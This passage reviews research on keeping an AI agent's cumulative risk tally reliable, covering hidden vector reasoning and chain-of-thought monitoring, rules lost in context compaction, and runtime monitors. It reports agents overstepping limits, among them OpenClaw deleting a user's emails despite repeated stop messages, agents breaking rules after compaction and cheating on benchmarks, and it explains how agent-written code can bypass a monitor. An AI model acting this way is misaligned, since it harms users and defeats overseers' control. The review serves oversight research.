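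An overseer enforcing a risk budget needs context regardless of this experiment's result. Even an overseer who can predict the hospital agent's next answer from its activations has to keep a tally of accumulated risk to judge whether that answer is permitted.

### Counting the steps that nobody can read

When a model reasons in words, those words interrupt its hidden computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model can compute between interruptions. This measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as written text.

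A computation's depth is the number of steps it takes when broken into simple operations, most of which combine two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. For Gemma 3 models, which write out their reasoning, the depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest.

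Long-term memory can extend the chain from one conversation to the next if the agent saves a vector, then later loads it, processes it and saves a new one. Saving "8 points used" as text would end the chain, because an overseer can read the note. If each use of the model has a depth of 5,000, the chain could be 500,000 steps long after 100 rounds of updating the vector. The model's size and the length of one conversation therefore don't limit the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that counting the updates would give a limit, but probably one too high to be reassuring.

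In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) also count vector memories, and define more specifically what ends a chain. Text ends a chain only if the model learned to produce it from material that people can understand, and developers have not added new symbols without a human meaning or converted the text into a code for activations. Under this definition, compaction into a written summary adds no depth. Their main definition includes memories that an agent updates only once a day or week, though they consider exempting these because faster loops allow much more hidden reasoning.

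Developers can calculate this measure before training a model, but it still counts text as ending the chain even if later training makes that text unintelligible.

A hidden tally could also add almost nothing to the measured depth and still be impossible for an auditor to read. The definition uses the shallowest calculation that gives the same result, and a vector that only adds up points needs very little depth. Adding 100 numbers in pairs takes seven steps. Sheffield and colleagues make a similar point about Mamba, a recurrent model whose updates are simple enough to combine this way, so its depth is only moderately higher than that of a standard model.

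### Are models that reason in vectors harder to monitor?

Sheffield and colleagues argue that models are harder to check when their memory is not written in words. Many seriously harmful plans require long chains of reasoning, and a model with low opaque depth has to write much of that reasoning down. A model that can reason in vectors may still write some of its thoughts, but training could more easily move the incriminating ones into the vectors. They also expect tools for interpreting activations to work less well on such models.

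They mention one possible example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its written reasoning is substantially less useful to monitors than that of earlier OpenAI models. Public evidence is consistent with greater depth being part of the reason, but the cause is unclear, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

A direct comparison of reasoning in text and in vectors gives a less pessimistic result. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (CoT means chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained small models to rely on hints in maths problems and general-knowledge questions. Some models reasoned in text and others in vectors. The vector models used two methods, called CODI and SIM-CoT. Monitors had to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer.

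In maths, written reasoning often revealed that the model had relied on the hint, because the answer contradicted the last calculation. This happened in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of cases where it did not. Reading the reasoning helped much less on general-knowledge questions, where the answer was missing from the text in only 26% of cases with reliance on the hint and 7% of cases without it. In maths, translating the vectors into words helped monitors about as much as written reasoning did, but the translations were mostly uninformative for general-knowledge questions.

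Probes trained on activations at the final answer did best overall. The table shows their scores on questions from the dataset used to train them and on questions from a different dataset. A score of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| How the model reasons | Maths, same dataset | Maths, new dataset | General knowledge, same dataset | General knowledge, new dataset |
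|---|---|---|---|---|
| In text | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| In vectors (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to activations matter more than whether the reasoning is written. The figures for familiar questions support this, but on new general-knowledge questions the probes lost much more accuracy for the models that reason in vectors. For SIM-CoT, they did little better than guessing.

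The two positions partly concern different dangers. A hint can change an answer directly, without long hidden reasoning, and it leaves a signal at the answer. Sheffield and colleagues worry about plans that take many steps, which this experiment didn't test. The experiment also used models with only one billion parameters and trained them to rely on the hints. But Sheffield and colleagues offer an argument about future systems, not a measurement.

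Like the hint, a tally kept in vectors has to affect the decision to answer or refuse, so a probe could look for it there. But the tally also has to persist through many updates before that decision. The drop on new questions suggests the hospital should test such a probe on conversations unlike those used to train it, especially long ones with totals near the limit.

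## What can erase or alter the agent's record?

A tally written in words is easier to check than one held in vectors, but an agent can use it only while the words remain in its context or memory. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent's harness must occasionally compact the context by replacing earlier text with a summary, which a language model usually writes. The agent loses anything the summary leaves out unless it is also stored elsewhere.

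### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting emails and continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

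Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. This is her own diagnosis, not the result of an investigation. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed one.

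In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could have this effect. They ran 100 sessions in which an agent had a similar inbox and instruction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a short message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary included the instruction.

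Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one session, the summary had also changed the task description to deleting promotional and spam emails. A summary can therefore change the task the agent works on, and restoring the missing rule may not correct that.

### Rules lost in the summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this effect in 1,323 runs across seven models. In each run, the agent received a rule, worked through harmless tasks that filled its context, and then got a request it could not fulfil without breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final action for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an outside address.

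No model broke the rule while the rule was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For comparison, agents that never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs.

For five of the models, Chen also had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 runs where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary left it out. Anyone who can place text where the agent will read it can make a summary more likely to omit a rule, and these figures include runs that tested this.

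Summaries that keep the rule might also differ in other ways from those that omit it, so Chen ran a more direct test with GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary. It also never broke the rule in a long context without compaction, so length alone wasn't the cause.

Chen then had each of three models write summaries for itself and for the other two. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

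| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came from its own summaries. When it worked from another model's, it broke the rule about half the time. The rule disappears in the summary, but the agent also affects how often the rule is broken. Working from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke it in a third of runs and DeepSeek in almost all of them. Chen's conclusion that the summariser causes the failure, not the agent, is therefore only partly right.

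Compaction also affected some types of rule much more than others. Five of the nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as writing emails only in English or using only one region's servers. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four matched norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 points. A summary can't remove what a model learned in training. An audit that tests only such norms could therefore miss the problem.

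A risk total has no such protection. A model may have learned to be careful with patient data, but it can't know from training that a particular research group has used 8 points today.

The risk also depends on how the harness shortens the history. As Chen cut the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. After four rounds of compaction, agents broke the rule in 78% of runs. They never broke it when the harness always kept the oldest message, which contained the rule, or when the rule was in a system message that compaction did not change.

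### Why studies disagree about how much is lost

Chen's tasks were artificial and the summaries deliberately short. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on realistic tasks lasting hours. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original's code. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth, although the summarizer was instructed to keep constraints.

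Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back. But part of the rise may be due to which runs lasted long enough to reach a tenth compaction. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. The OpenAI models also usually went through many more compactions per run.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations and collected others from software bug reports. The shares of missing rules vary widely:

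| Rules tested | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| Three rules against cheating, first compaction (Salle and colleagues) | 31% |
| The same rules, tenth compaction | 64% |
| Users' instructions in real coding sessions | 19% |
| Constraints inserted into long conversations (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | 83% |
| Constraints from software bug reports | at least 71% |

Much of the difference arises because the studies count different instructions as rules. In the real coding sessions, the most common instructions described what to build, and summaries lost only 6% of those because the agent needs them to continue. Summaries lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested only conditions on how to do a task, so the 36% and 37% figures are a fairer comparison with their results than the overall 19%.

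Their conversations were also harder to summarise. Each constraint appeared once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text, and some of the conversations combined more than a hundred separate chats. With only 10,000 tokens of text, some summarisers kept about 90% of the constraints in one of the three datasets. The models mattered as well. Most of their summarisers were fairly small open-weight models, and two of the methods cut text instead of summarising it, which removed almost every constraint.

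Losing a rule doesn't always explain why an agent breaks it. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in their context.

### Losing the total

These studies measure whether a rule survives, but none measures how often a summary would change a running total, for example from 8 points to 6. Even Chen's spending rule limits each purchase to $100, so the agent can follow it without knowing what it has already spent.

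The rule and the total can be lost separately. Suppose the hospital agent's summary keeps the 10-point limit but omits that a group has used 8 points. If the agent starts again from zero, it could disclose another 10 points' worth of data, for a total of 18. The agent could also count an answer twice. Suppose the summary's total of 8 already includes the latest 3-point answer, which the harness also keeps among the recent messages. If the agent adds those 3 points again, it gets 11 and refuses every further request.

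Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *CompAct-Bench*, which measures whether agents can resume their work after compaction. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted a successful run partway through, and replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long. The agent finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks with summaries from twelve recent models, and 68.5% with those from the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. It was allowed only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so some failures may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

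The effect of compaction's timing depended heavily on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, the findings existed only in the conversation, and success fell from 53% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 35% when it came three quarters of the way through. In programming, the agent's work was saved in files, and success rose from 64% to 86% as compaction moved between the same two points. Even without a summary, an agent that resumed from its saved files three quarters of the way through succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% when it started from the original files with the same number of actions.

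This suggests that a tally in a file would survive compaction much better than one in the conversation, if the agent knows the file exists and reads it. Some summaries also contained errors. They presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent then stopped too early. In the hospital, a similar error could turn "drafted a 3-point answer" into "sent a 3-point answer".

### Memories that lose their limits

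Many agents also keep a memory between conversations. A language model reads past conversations and writes short entries for later use, a step called consolidation. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied entries that keep a claim but drop the limits on its use. They call this authority collapse. For example, a user's own statement and an unconfirmed report from someone else can both become "The user lives in Seattle", though only the first would justify changing the user's profile.

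The hospital agent could make a similar mistake with its limit. If a researcher writes that the ethics board has doubled the group's budget, the agent might store "This group's budget is 20 points". In a later conversation, nothing in the entry would show that the figure came from the researcher rather than the hospital. The agent would then disclose too much even if its tally were correct.

Zhan and colleagues tested 49 combinations of memory-writing methods and models, and found authority collapse in 48. On average, it affected 17.8% of the claims that should not have authorised an action. The systems stored only 26% of these claims, so about two thirds of the stored ones had lost their limits. The one combination without authority collapse stored none of these claims. Models given memories without any source took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases.

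The proposed remedy is to label each memory with what its source may authorise. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, these labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0% and left the success rate on legitimate tasks at about 40%. But the labels depended on a model correctly identifying the message behind each memory, and on a simple policy that gave users more authority than tools. A label also doesn't establish that a claim is still true. For example, a budget increase from the hospital remains correctly labelled after the hospital withdraws it.

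### Stale and misplaced memories

A running total is especially likely to become outdated, because every answer that adds points makes the previous figure wrong. An agent that adds a new memory after each answer might have entries of 3, 5 and 8 points for the same group, and retrieve the outdated 5. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which memories that only added entries performed worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Withdrawing the contradicted entries kept the agent accurate.

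In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how such problems grow as an agent's memory fills up during ordinary use. When they ran an agent on emails from the energy company Enron, violations increased with or without memory because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. Counting violations over time would therefore have been a misleading measure of memory's effect. Instead, they saved copies of the memory at different points and tested each copy with the same requests. They counted a violation only if the agent did not commit it without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored entry.

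With this method, violations still tended to increase as memory grew, across eight kinds of memory. The highest rates came from requests selected because they had caused violations in a pilot, so those rates don't show how common the problem is in normal use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

Office agents went wrong in three main ways, and each could also affect a tally:

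- **Information crossed contexts.** An agent used internal figures in a reply to an outside party. The hospital agent could likewise retrieve one group's total for another group.
- **Old information overrode a correction.** An agent used a stored postcode although the current email thread had corrected it.
- **A summary merged separate facts.** Two employees were due severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, the memory recorded a range, and the agent promised a third employee £20,000.

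The harness can inspect the retrieved memories before the agent answers, which reveals some of the risk. In two tests, a monitor that compared these memories with the request identified 97% and 98% of the violations. A hospital would also need to know its false alarm rate, because these figures would mean little if the monitor also flagged most harmless requests.

### Going back to an earlier state

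A harness may save an agent's state and restore it after a crash or a mistake. Restoring a copy in an auditor's sandbox is harmless, but restoring the live agent doesn't undo its real actions. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes "unrecorded external effects", where an action's consequences remain but the restored agent has no record of the action.

Suppose the hospital agent saves its state when its total is 5 points, then gives a 3-point answer and crashes. After the restart, its memory file shows 5, but the true total is 8 because the researchers still have the answer. The agent's notes and conversation agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

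An agent may also repeat an action after its state is restored. In *ACRFence* (2026), agents carried out an irreversible action twice in all 10 trials with a restored state and in none of the 10 without one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the internal records that led to it. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers include any way to roll an agent back.

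A restored agent can also have the opposite problem and keep traces of something that should have been removed. Servers often save a model's intermediate calculations, called the KV cache, to avoid processing the same text again. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests in which the server kept this cache after the harness had abandoned a line of work. The leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. An auditor who read only the restored conversation could not have seen the cause.

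The harness can avoid the hospital's problem by keeping the tally outside the state it restores and adding the points before it releases an answer. If the system crashes after adding the points but before releasing the answer, the tally will be too high. The group may lose 3 points of its budget unnecessarily, but the agent won't exceed the limit.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy for compaction is to pin the rules, which means storing them separately and putting them back word for word after each compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the context.

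Pinning failed when a recent message falsely claimed to be from the operator and cancelled the rule. Violations rose to 17%, or 10% when the pinned text included a statement that nothing in the conversation could override it. Real and false updates reach the model as the same kind of text, so a reliable solution needs a separate channel for the operator's instructions. Pinning also works only for rules that someone can write down and quote.

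Pinning rules also requires identifying them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small language model to pick out constraints from each user message and store them in a separate list. This preserved over 90% of the constraints, and models given the list along with the summary followed the constraints 93% to 96% of the time.

Neither method can keep a running total without modification. A pinned note reading "8 points used" becomes false as soon as the agent gives another 1-point answer, and repeating it word for word preserves the error. The list of constraints omits the points because it draws only on the user's messages, and the points come from the agent's answers. The hospital could pin the 10-point limit, but it would need a counter for the total.

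### Checking a memory before acting on it

An agent can also check a stored fact before relying on it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that whether to check should depend on the action as well as the memory. A two-month-old address may be good enough for sending printed documents but not for sending something valuable.

A check is worth doing only if the result could change what the agent does. Suppose the hospital agent's file shows 5 points, and the true total could be up to 3 points higher. A 2-point answer is safe either way, because the new total would be at most 10. A 3-point answer could bring the total to 11, so the agent should check first.

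If checks are unreliable, the agent should sometimes skip the check and refuse to act. Suppose a memory has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check gives the right answer 90% of the time, and refusing loses 1 unit of value. A reassuring check lowers the chance that the memory is wrong to about 1.2%. If acting on a wrong memory would lose more than 82 units, acting after a reassuring check still has a higher expected loss than refusing, so checking is pointless. If it would lose less than 2 units, the agent should act whatever the check shows. Between these two values, a check can change the decision, and is worth making if it reduces the expected loss by more than the loss from checking.

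Wang, Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it in two simulated environments. In the first, it approved no harmful actions that resulted from bad memories, and its checks cost 34% less than those of a similar gate that did not adapt to earlier results. But it approved an action in only 44% of cases, and 7% of all runs ended in harm when the agent's planning mistakes were included. In the second environment, where they used a simpler version of the gate, 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action that the gate had approved.

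The gate works only if it can identify the conditions an action depends on. For example, it won't check whether the group has points left unless that is identified as a condition for answering. It also needs to check against a record more reliable than the agent's memory, such as the database's count of answers.

### Recording what changes hands

Auditors can find where a record went wrong if the harness logs each step that moves or rewrites information. Shah and Kathrotia call these steps state transfers, which include compaction, writing to memory, taking an action, restoring an earlier state and passing work to another agent. A transfer can let in unchecked content, lose something in rewriting, or restore only part of the earlier state. For compaction, the harness would record which identifiers and constraints went in and which came out. For a restored state, it would record which outside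 effects had already happened.

They tested this on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault. The table compares their records with a log of tool calls and with a standard format for tracing agents.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| State transfers, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% |
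| State transfers, with a language model's checks | 98.3% | 0% |

The fixed checks missed a fault only when a summary dropped a constraint but kept every identifier. The comparison favours state-transfer records, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault these records are designed to expose. It still shows that a log of tool calls can be accurate and leave out the step that caused a violation. Shah and Kathrotia haven't yet tested the system on live agents in normal use.

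One kind of planted fault resembles a wrong running total. After a restart, an agent can reuse a single-use approval because its restored state no longer shows that the approval was used. The harness therefore keeps a count of each approval's uses outside the agent's context, where neither a summary nor a restart can change it. Of the 240 runs, 20 had this fault, and the full records missed only 2 of the 120 faulty runs of all kinds. The test did not cover adding up risks of different sizes.

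## Can a separate monitor keep the total instead of the agent?

A count kept outside the agent's context survives compaction and restarts, so the hospital could keep the whole tally in a monitor and make every answer pass through that monitor. Even if the agent forgot or ignored a research group's total, the group would receive at most 10 points' worth of answers, as long as the monitor's total was right.

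### Stopping at the first violation

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before it breaks a rule. He modelled such monitors as security automata, which have a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each permitted step. If the table has no entry for a step from the current state, the monitor stops the program. One of his examples bans sending messages after reading a file. It needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no entry for sending.

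For the hospital's limit, the states are the totals from 0 to 10. At a total of 8, the table has entries for 1-point and 2-point answers, which lead to 9 and 10, but none for answers worth more points.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing that follows can undo it. The hospital's limit qualifies, because a total above 10 never comes back down. Two other kinds of rule don't:

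- **Something must eventually happen.** Suppose every group must eventually receive an answer. No finite run breaks this rule, because the answer might still come. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, but stopping the agent at the deadline doesn't produce the answer.
- **Nobody may infer a secret.** Whether an answer reveals something about a patient depends on what the answer would have been if the patient's record were different. The monitor sees only the run that happened, so it has to enforce a substitute, such as a points limit.

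Separate monitors can also work in sequence. Schneider showed that together they enforce each monitor's rules, so the hospital could add a second limit without rebuilding the first monitor.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Stopping the hospital's agent would let one oversized question end the service for everyone. An edit automaton can instead change the agent's actions. Fuentes Carranza and Fong (2018), in *Brokering Policies and Execution Monitors for IoT Middleware*, give a practical version for messages between smart-home devices. For each state and incoming message, a table gives the next state and a list of messages to pass on. An empty list suppresses the message, and a longer list adds new ones. In the hospital, the monitor could replace a 3-point answer at a total of 8 with a refusal, leave the total at 8, and let the agent continue.

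Replacing a forbidden step adds little to what a monitor can enforce, and Schneider treats it as much the same as stopping. A monitor can enforce more if it can hold actions back or add new ones. Suppose the hospital requires a register entry for every answer, either before or after the answer goes out. If a monitor that can only stop the agent lets an answer out before the entry is made, the agent may crash without making it. If the monitor blocks the answer, it may stop a run that would have complied. An edit automaton can hold the answer until the agent makes the entry, or make the entry itself.

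*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) describes two requirements for such a monitor. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor leaves a run essentially unchanged if the run already obeys the rule, so a monitor that refuses every question is sound but not transparent.

They also sort actions by whether a monitor can suppress them, insert them, do both, or only observe them. For example, a monitor can block an email, but it can't hold one back while reporting it as sent if the agent needs to read the reply before its next step.

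### What a small memory costs

A monitor that holds actions back has to store them. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) uses the largest class of finite-automaton rules that an edit automaton with finitely many states can enforce. In the automaton for such a rule, every loop includes a state in which the run so far is acceptable. Without this condition, a run could loop forever without becoming acceptable, and the monitor would have to store more and more actions.

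In *Execution monitoring enforcement under memory-limitation constraints*, Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi (2008) introduced bounded history automata to classify the rules that monitors with a fixed amount of memory can enforce. *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement* covers a monitor that has to discard some held events to make room for new ones when its store is full.

The monitor needs only 4 bits per research group to enforce the hospital's limit, or 200 bits for 50 groups. With less memory, it would have to round. Suppose it could store only the totals 0, 4, 8 and 10 and always rounded up to be safe. It would be sound but not transparent, because after three 1-point answers its total would be 10 and it would refuse everything else, although the true total was 3.

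Discarding a counter is worse. If the monitor made room by deleting the total of the longest-inactive group, that group's total would restart from zero.

### One request through the monitor

For each request, the hospital's monitor would do the following:

1. Work out how many points the answer would add.
2. Subtract the group's total from 10 to get the remaining budget.
3. If the answer fits, add its points to the total and release it. Otherwise, send a refusal and leave the total unchanged.

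Suppose a group with a total of 6 asks for answers worth 3, 2 and 1 points, in that order. The monitor releases the first, which brings the total to 9. It refuses the second because only 1 point remains, then releases the third.

This procedure can fail if two requests run at once. Suppose the total is 6 and two 3-point requests arrive together. Both checks read a total of 6, so both answers pass, and the group has now received 12 points' worth of answers in total. If each process then writes its own result, 6 + 3, the monitor records a total of 9 and will release another 1-point answer.

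The remedy is to check the total and add to it in a single operation that no other request can interrupt. The monitor then reads 9 on the second check and refuses the request. If several copies of the monitor run on different machines, they have to agree on the total before any of them answers, which takes time.

The procedure also requires the monitor to know in advance how many points a query will add. Suppose a count adds 1 point if it covers many patients but 4 points if it covers fewer than ten. The monitor could run the query and hold the answer until it has worked out the points. But if the group has 3 points left, the researchers could infer from a refusal that the count is below ten.

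A safer method is to reserve 4 points before running the query and return the unused ones afterwards. The monitor then refuses every such question once fewer than 4 points remain, even those that would have added only 1. The group shouldn't see its exact balance, because the number of returned points reveals the size of the count. For actions that the monitor can't hold back, such as starting a job that adds points depending on how long it runs, reserving the maximum is the only way to guarantee staying within the limit.

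### Rules over the whole path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a monitor of this kind for all the agents in an organisation. Each rule is a function that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the action it proposes, and a record shared between agents, and returns the probability that the action would break the rule. The monitor then lets the action through, pauses it (for example, to ask a person for approval), or blocks it and ends the task.

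The monitor keeps a few values instead of rereading every step each time, such as the highest sensitivity of the data the agent has accessed, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. The hospital could add a points counter to these values, and would need to, because the proposed rule against leaking data uses only the highest sensitivity so far and doesn't add up disclosures.

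The shared record matters when two agents serve the same research group. If each kept its own total, the group could receive 20 points' worth of answers. Kaptein and colleagues describe software from the company Kyvvu in which updates to this record can take time to reach every running agent. They acknowledge that the software may therefore miss violations when many agents act at once. They consider delayed updates good enough for most rules, but the hospital's total would need the stricter kind of update.

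The same inputs must give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. To combine the rules, the monitor treats them as independent and calculates the probability that the action breaks at least one. If the action has a 5% chance of breaking each of ten rules, the combined score is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The monitor might then block an action that no single rule would have blocked.

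Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and at least two of them work for Kyvvu. The company's software currently treats the scores as measures of severity, because nobody has enough labelled runs to check whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. An exact points limit avoids this problem, because the rule returns 1 if the answer would exceed the budget and 0 otherwise.

### Rules inside the operating system

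A monitor can also run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files or use the network. Galletta (2026) built one for Linux, called BPFence, described in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*. One of its rules targets an attacker who reads a private login key, connects to another machine and then runs a command. Each step is ordinary by itself, so the monitor records whether the program has taken the first two in that order and kills it if it then attempts the third.

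The kernel can block some events but can only observe others after they happen. BPFence's compiler rejects any rule that requires the kernel to block an event it can only observe, before the rule takes effect. For a missed deadline, the compiler allows only an alert. Galletta proved that the monitor design raises no false alarms and misses no violations if the monitor receives every relevant event.

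The table shows how much time different rules added to opening and closing a file, which took 1,318 nanoseconds without the monitor.

| Contents of the rule | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ban | 240 ns | 18.2% |
| 20 bans | 295 ns | 22.4% |
| 10 remembered facts | 432 ns | 32.8% |
| 1 ban that doesn't involve a file's location | 71 ns | 5.4% |

Most of the fixed overhead comes from looking up the file's location. In a test with a busy web server, a rule set that included the login-key rule reduced requests served per second by 5.5%. This small slowdown would affect an agent even less, because each call to a language model usually takes far longer than these checks.

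BPFence also handled all seven attack patterns in Galletta's main test correctly and left the matching harmless programs alone. But he wrote the rules for those patterns and tried one attack program and one harmless program for each, so the test is weak evidence of how BPFence would handle unfamiliar attacks.

The hospital couldn't use BPFence as it stands to enforce its limit. The monitor can record that an event happened and count events within a time window, but Galletta leaves more complex calculations over events to future work. In addition, the kernel can detect that a file is being read or data is being sent, but not how much a sentence discloses about a patient.

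### A limit for each step

The monitors described so far compare an action with the whole remaining budget, so an agent can use it all early. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the budget over the remaining steps instead:

largest permitted cost of this step = remaining budget / remaining steps

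The monitor lowers this threshold further when conditions look dangerous, such as in dense traffic. If the proposed action's risk exceeds the threshold, the monitor substitutes a safer action.

With a budget of 10 points and five expected requests, the first answer could add at most 2 points. If it added 1, the next could add at most 9 / 4 = 2.25. The monitor would refuse a 3-point first answer, which the hospital's rule permits. This different rule may be worthwhile if the hospital wants to keep some budget for later questions.

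Tomashevskiy's proof that the total stays within the budget assumes that the thresholds add up to no more than the budget, but they often add up to more. If the agent uses none of the budget, the five thresholds are 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, which add up to about 22.8. The total still stays within the budget because no threshold is ever larger than the budget remaining at that step, provided that the risk estimates are correct and there is a substitute action that fits the threshold. The hospital always has such an action, because refusing adds no points, but a car surrounded by traffic may not.

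In four simulated driving tasks, the monitor reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The comparison was with the same driving policy without any monitor, so it doesn't establish that dividing up the remaining budget works better than a fixed threshold.

### Actions that bypass the monitor

A monitor's total includes only what passes through the monitor. An agent that can write and run code might query the patient database directly, and the monitor would add nothing to its total. Even if the code passes through the monitor, one script can contain hundreds of queries that the monitor counts as a single step. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also distinguish a monitor that runs only when the agent's software calls it from one that sits on the agent's only route to the outside, and argue that only the second can provide a guarantee.

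The hospital can create such a route by giving the database password to the monitor instead of the agent. A script that tries to reach the database by another path then fails. A kernel monitor can help because it also observes programs that the agent writes itself. Galletta's version passes a program's history on to any new programs it starts, and recognises a file even under another name. Lanotte and colleagues put their monitor on separate hardware with no internet or USB connection, so that malicious software in the controller can't reach it.

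None of this covers what people do with the answers afterwards, such as two groups pooling theirs.

### Prices that depend on meaning

A separate monitor can add reliably, but the risk values it assigns may be unreliable. Moving the tally out of the agent doesn't help if the monitor assesses the risk at a count of 41 separately from the risk at a count of 42.

Differential privacy can score how much a count with added noise discloses, but someone or something has to judge this for free text, such as a summary of a patient's treatment. A language model could propose the score and ordinary code could add it to the total, as in the method that used a model to label each step and code to update the rule. The hospital should store each proposed score, because the model might give a different one if an auditor ran it again. When the model is uncertain, the hospital could also use the highest plausible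 score, though it would then refuse some harmless requests.

### Does the agent still need a tally?

A monitor can keep an agent within its limit without helping it do its work. If a study must end with a 2-point summary, an agent that doesn't know its balance may use up those points earlier, and the monitor then has to block the summary. The hospital could program the monitor to reserve points for the summary, using the minimum budgets that define the permitted set, but this requires knowing in advance what each study must include.

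The harness can instead show the monitor's count to the agent. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with limits on the number of tool calls. Its Budget Tracker adds a short note after each tool result with the number of calls used and left. The table shows the results for three kinds of task, each with a different Gemini model.

| Task and limit on calls | Success without the count | Success with the count | Average calls without | Average calls with |
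|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Customer service, 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Customer service, 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Coding, 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| Coding, 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 | 55.1 |

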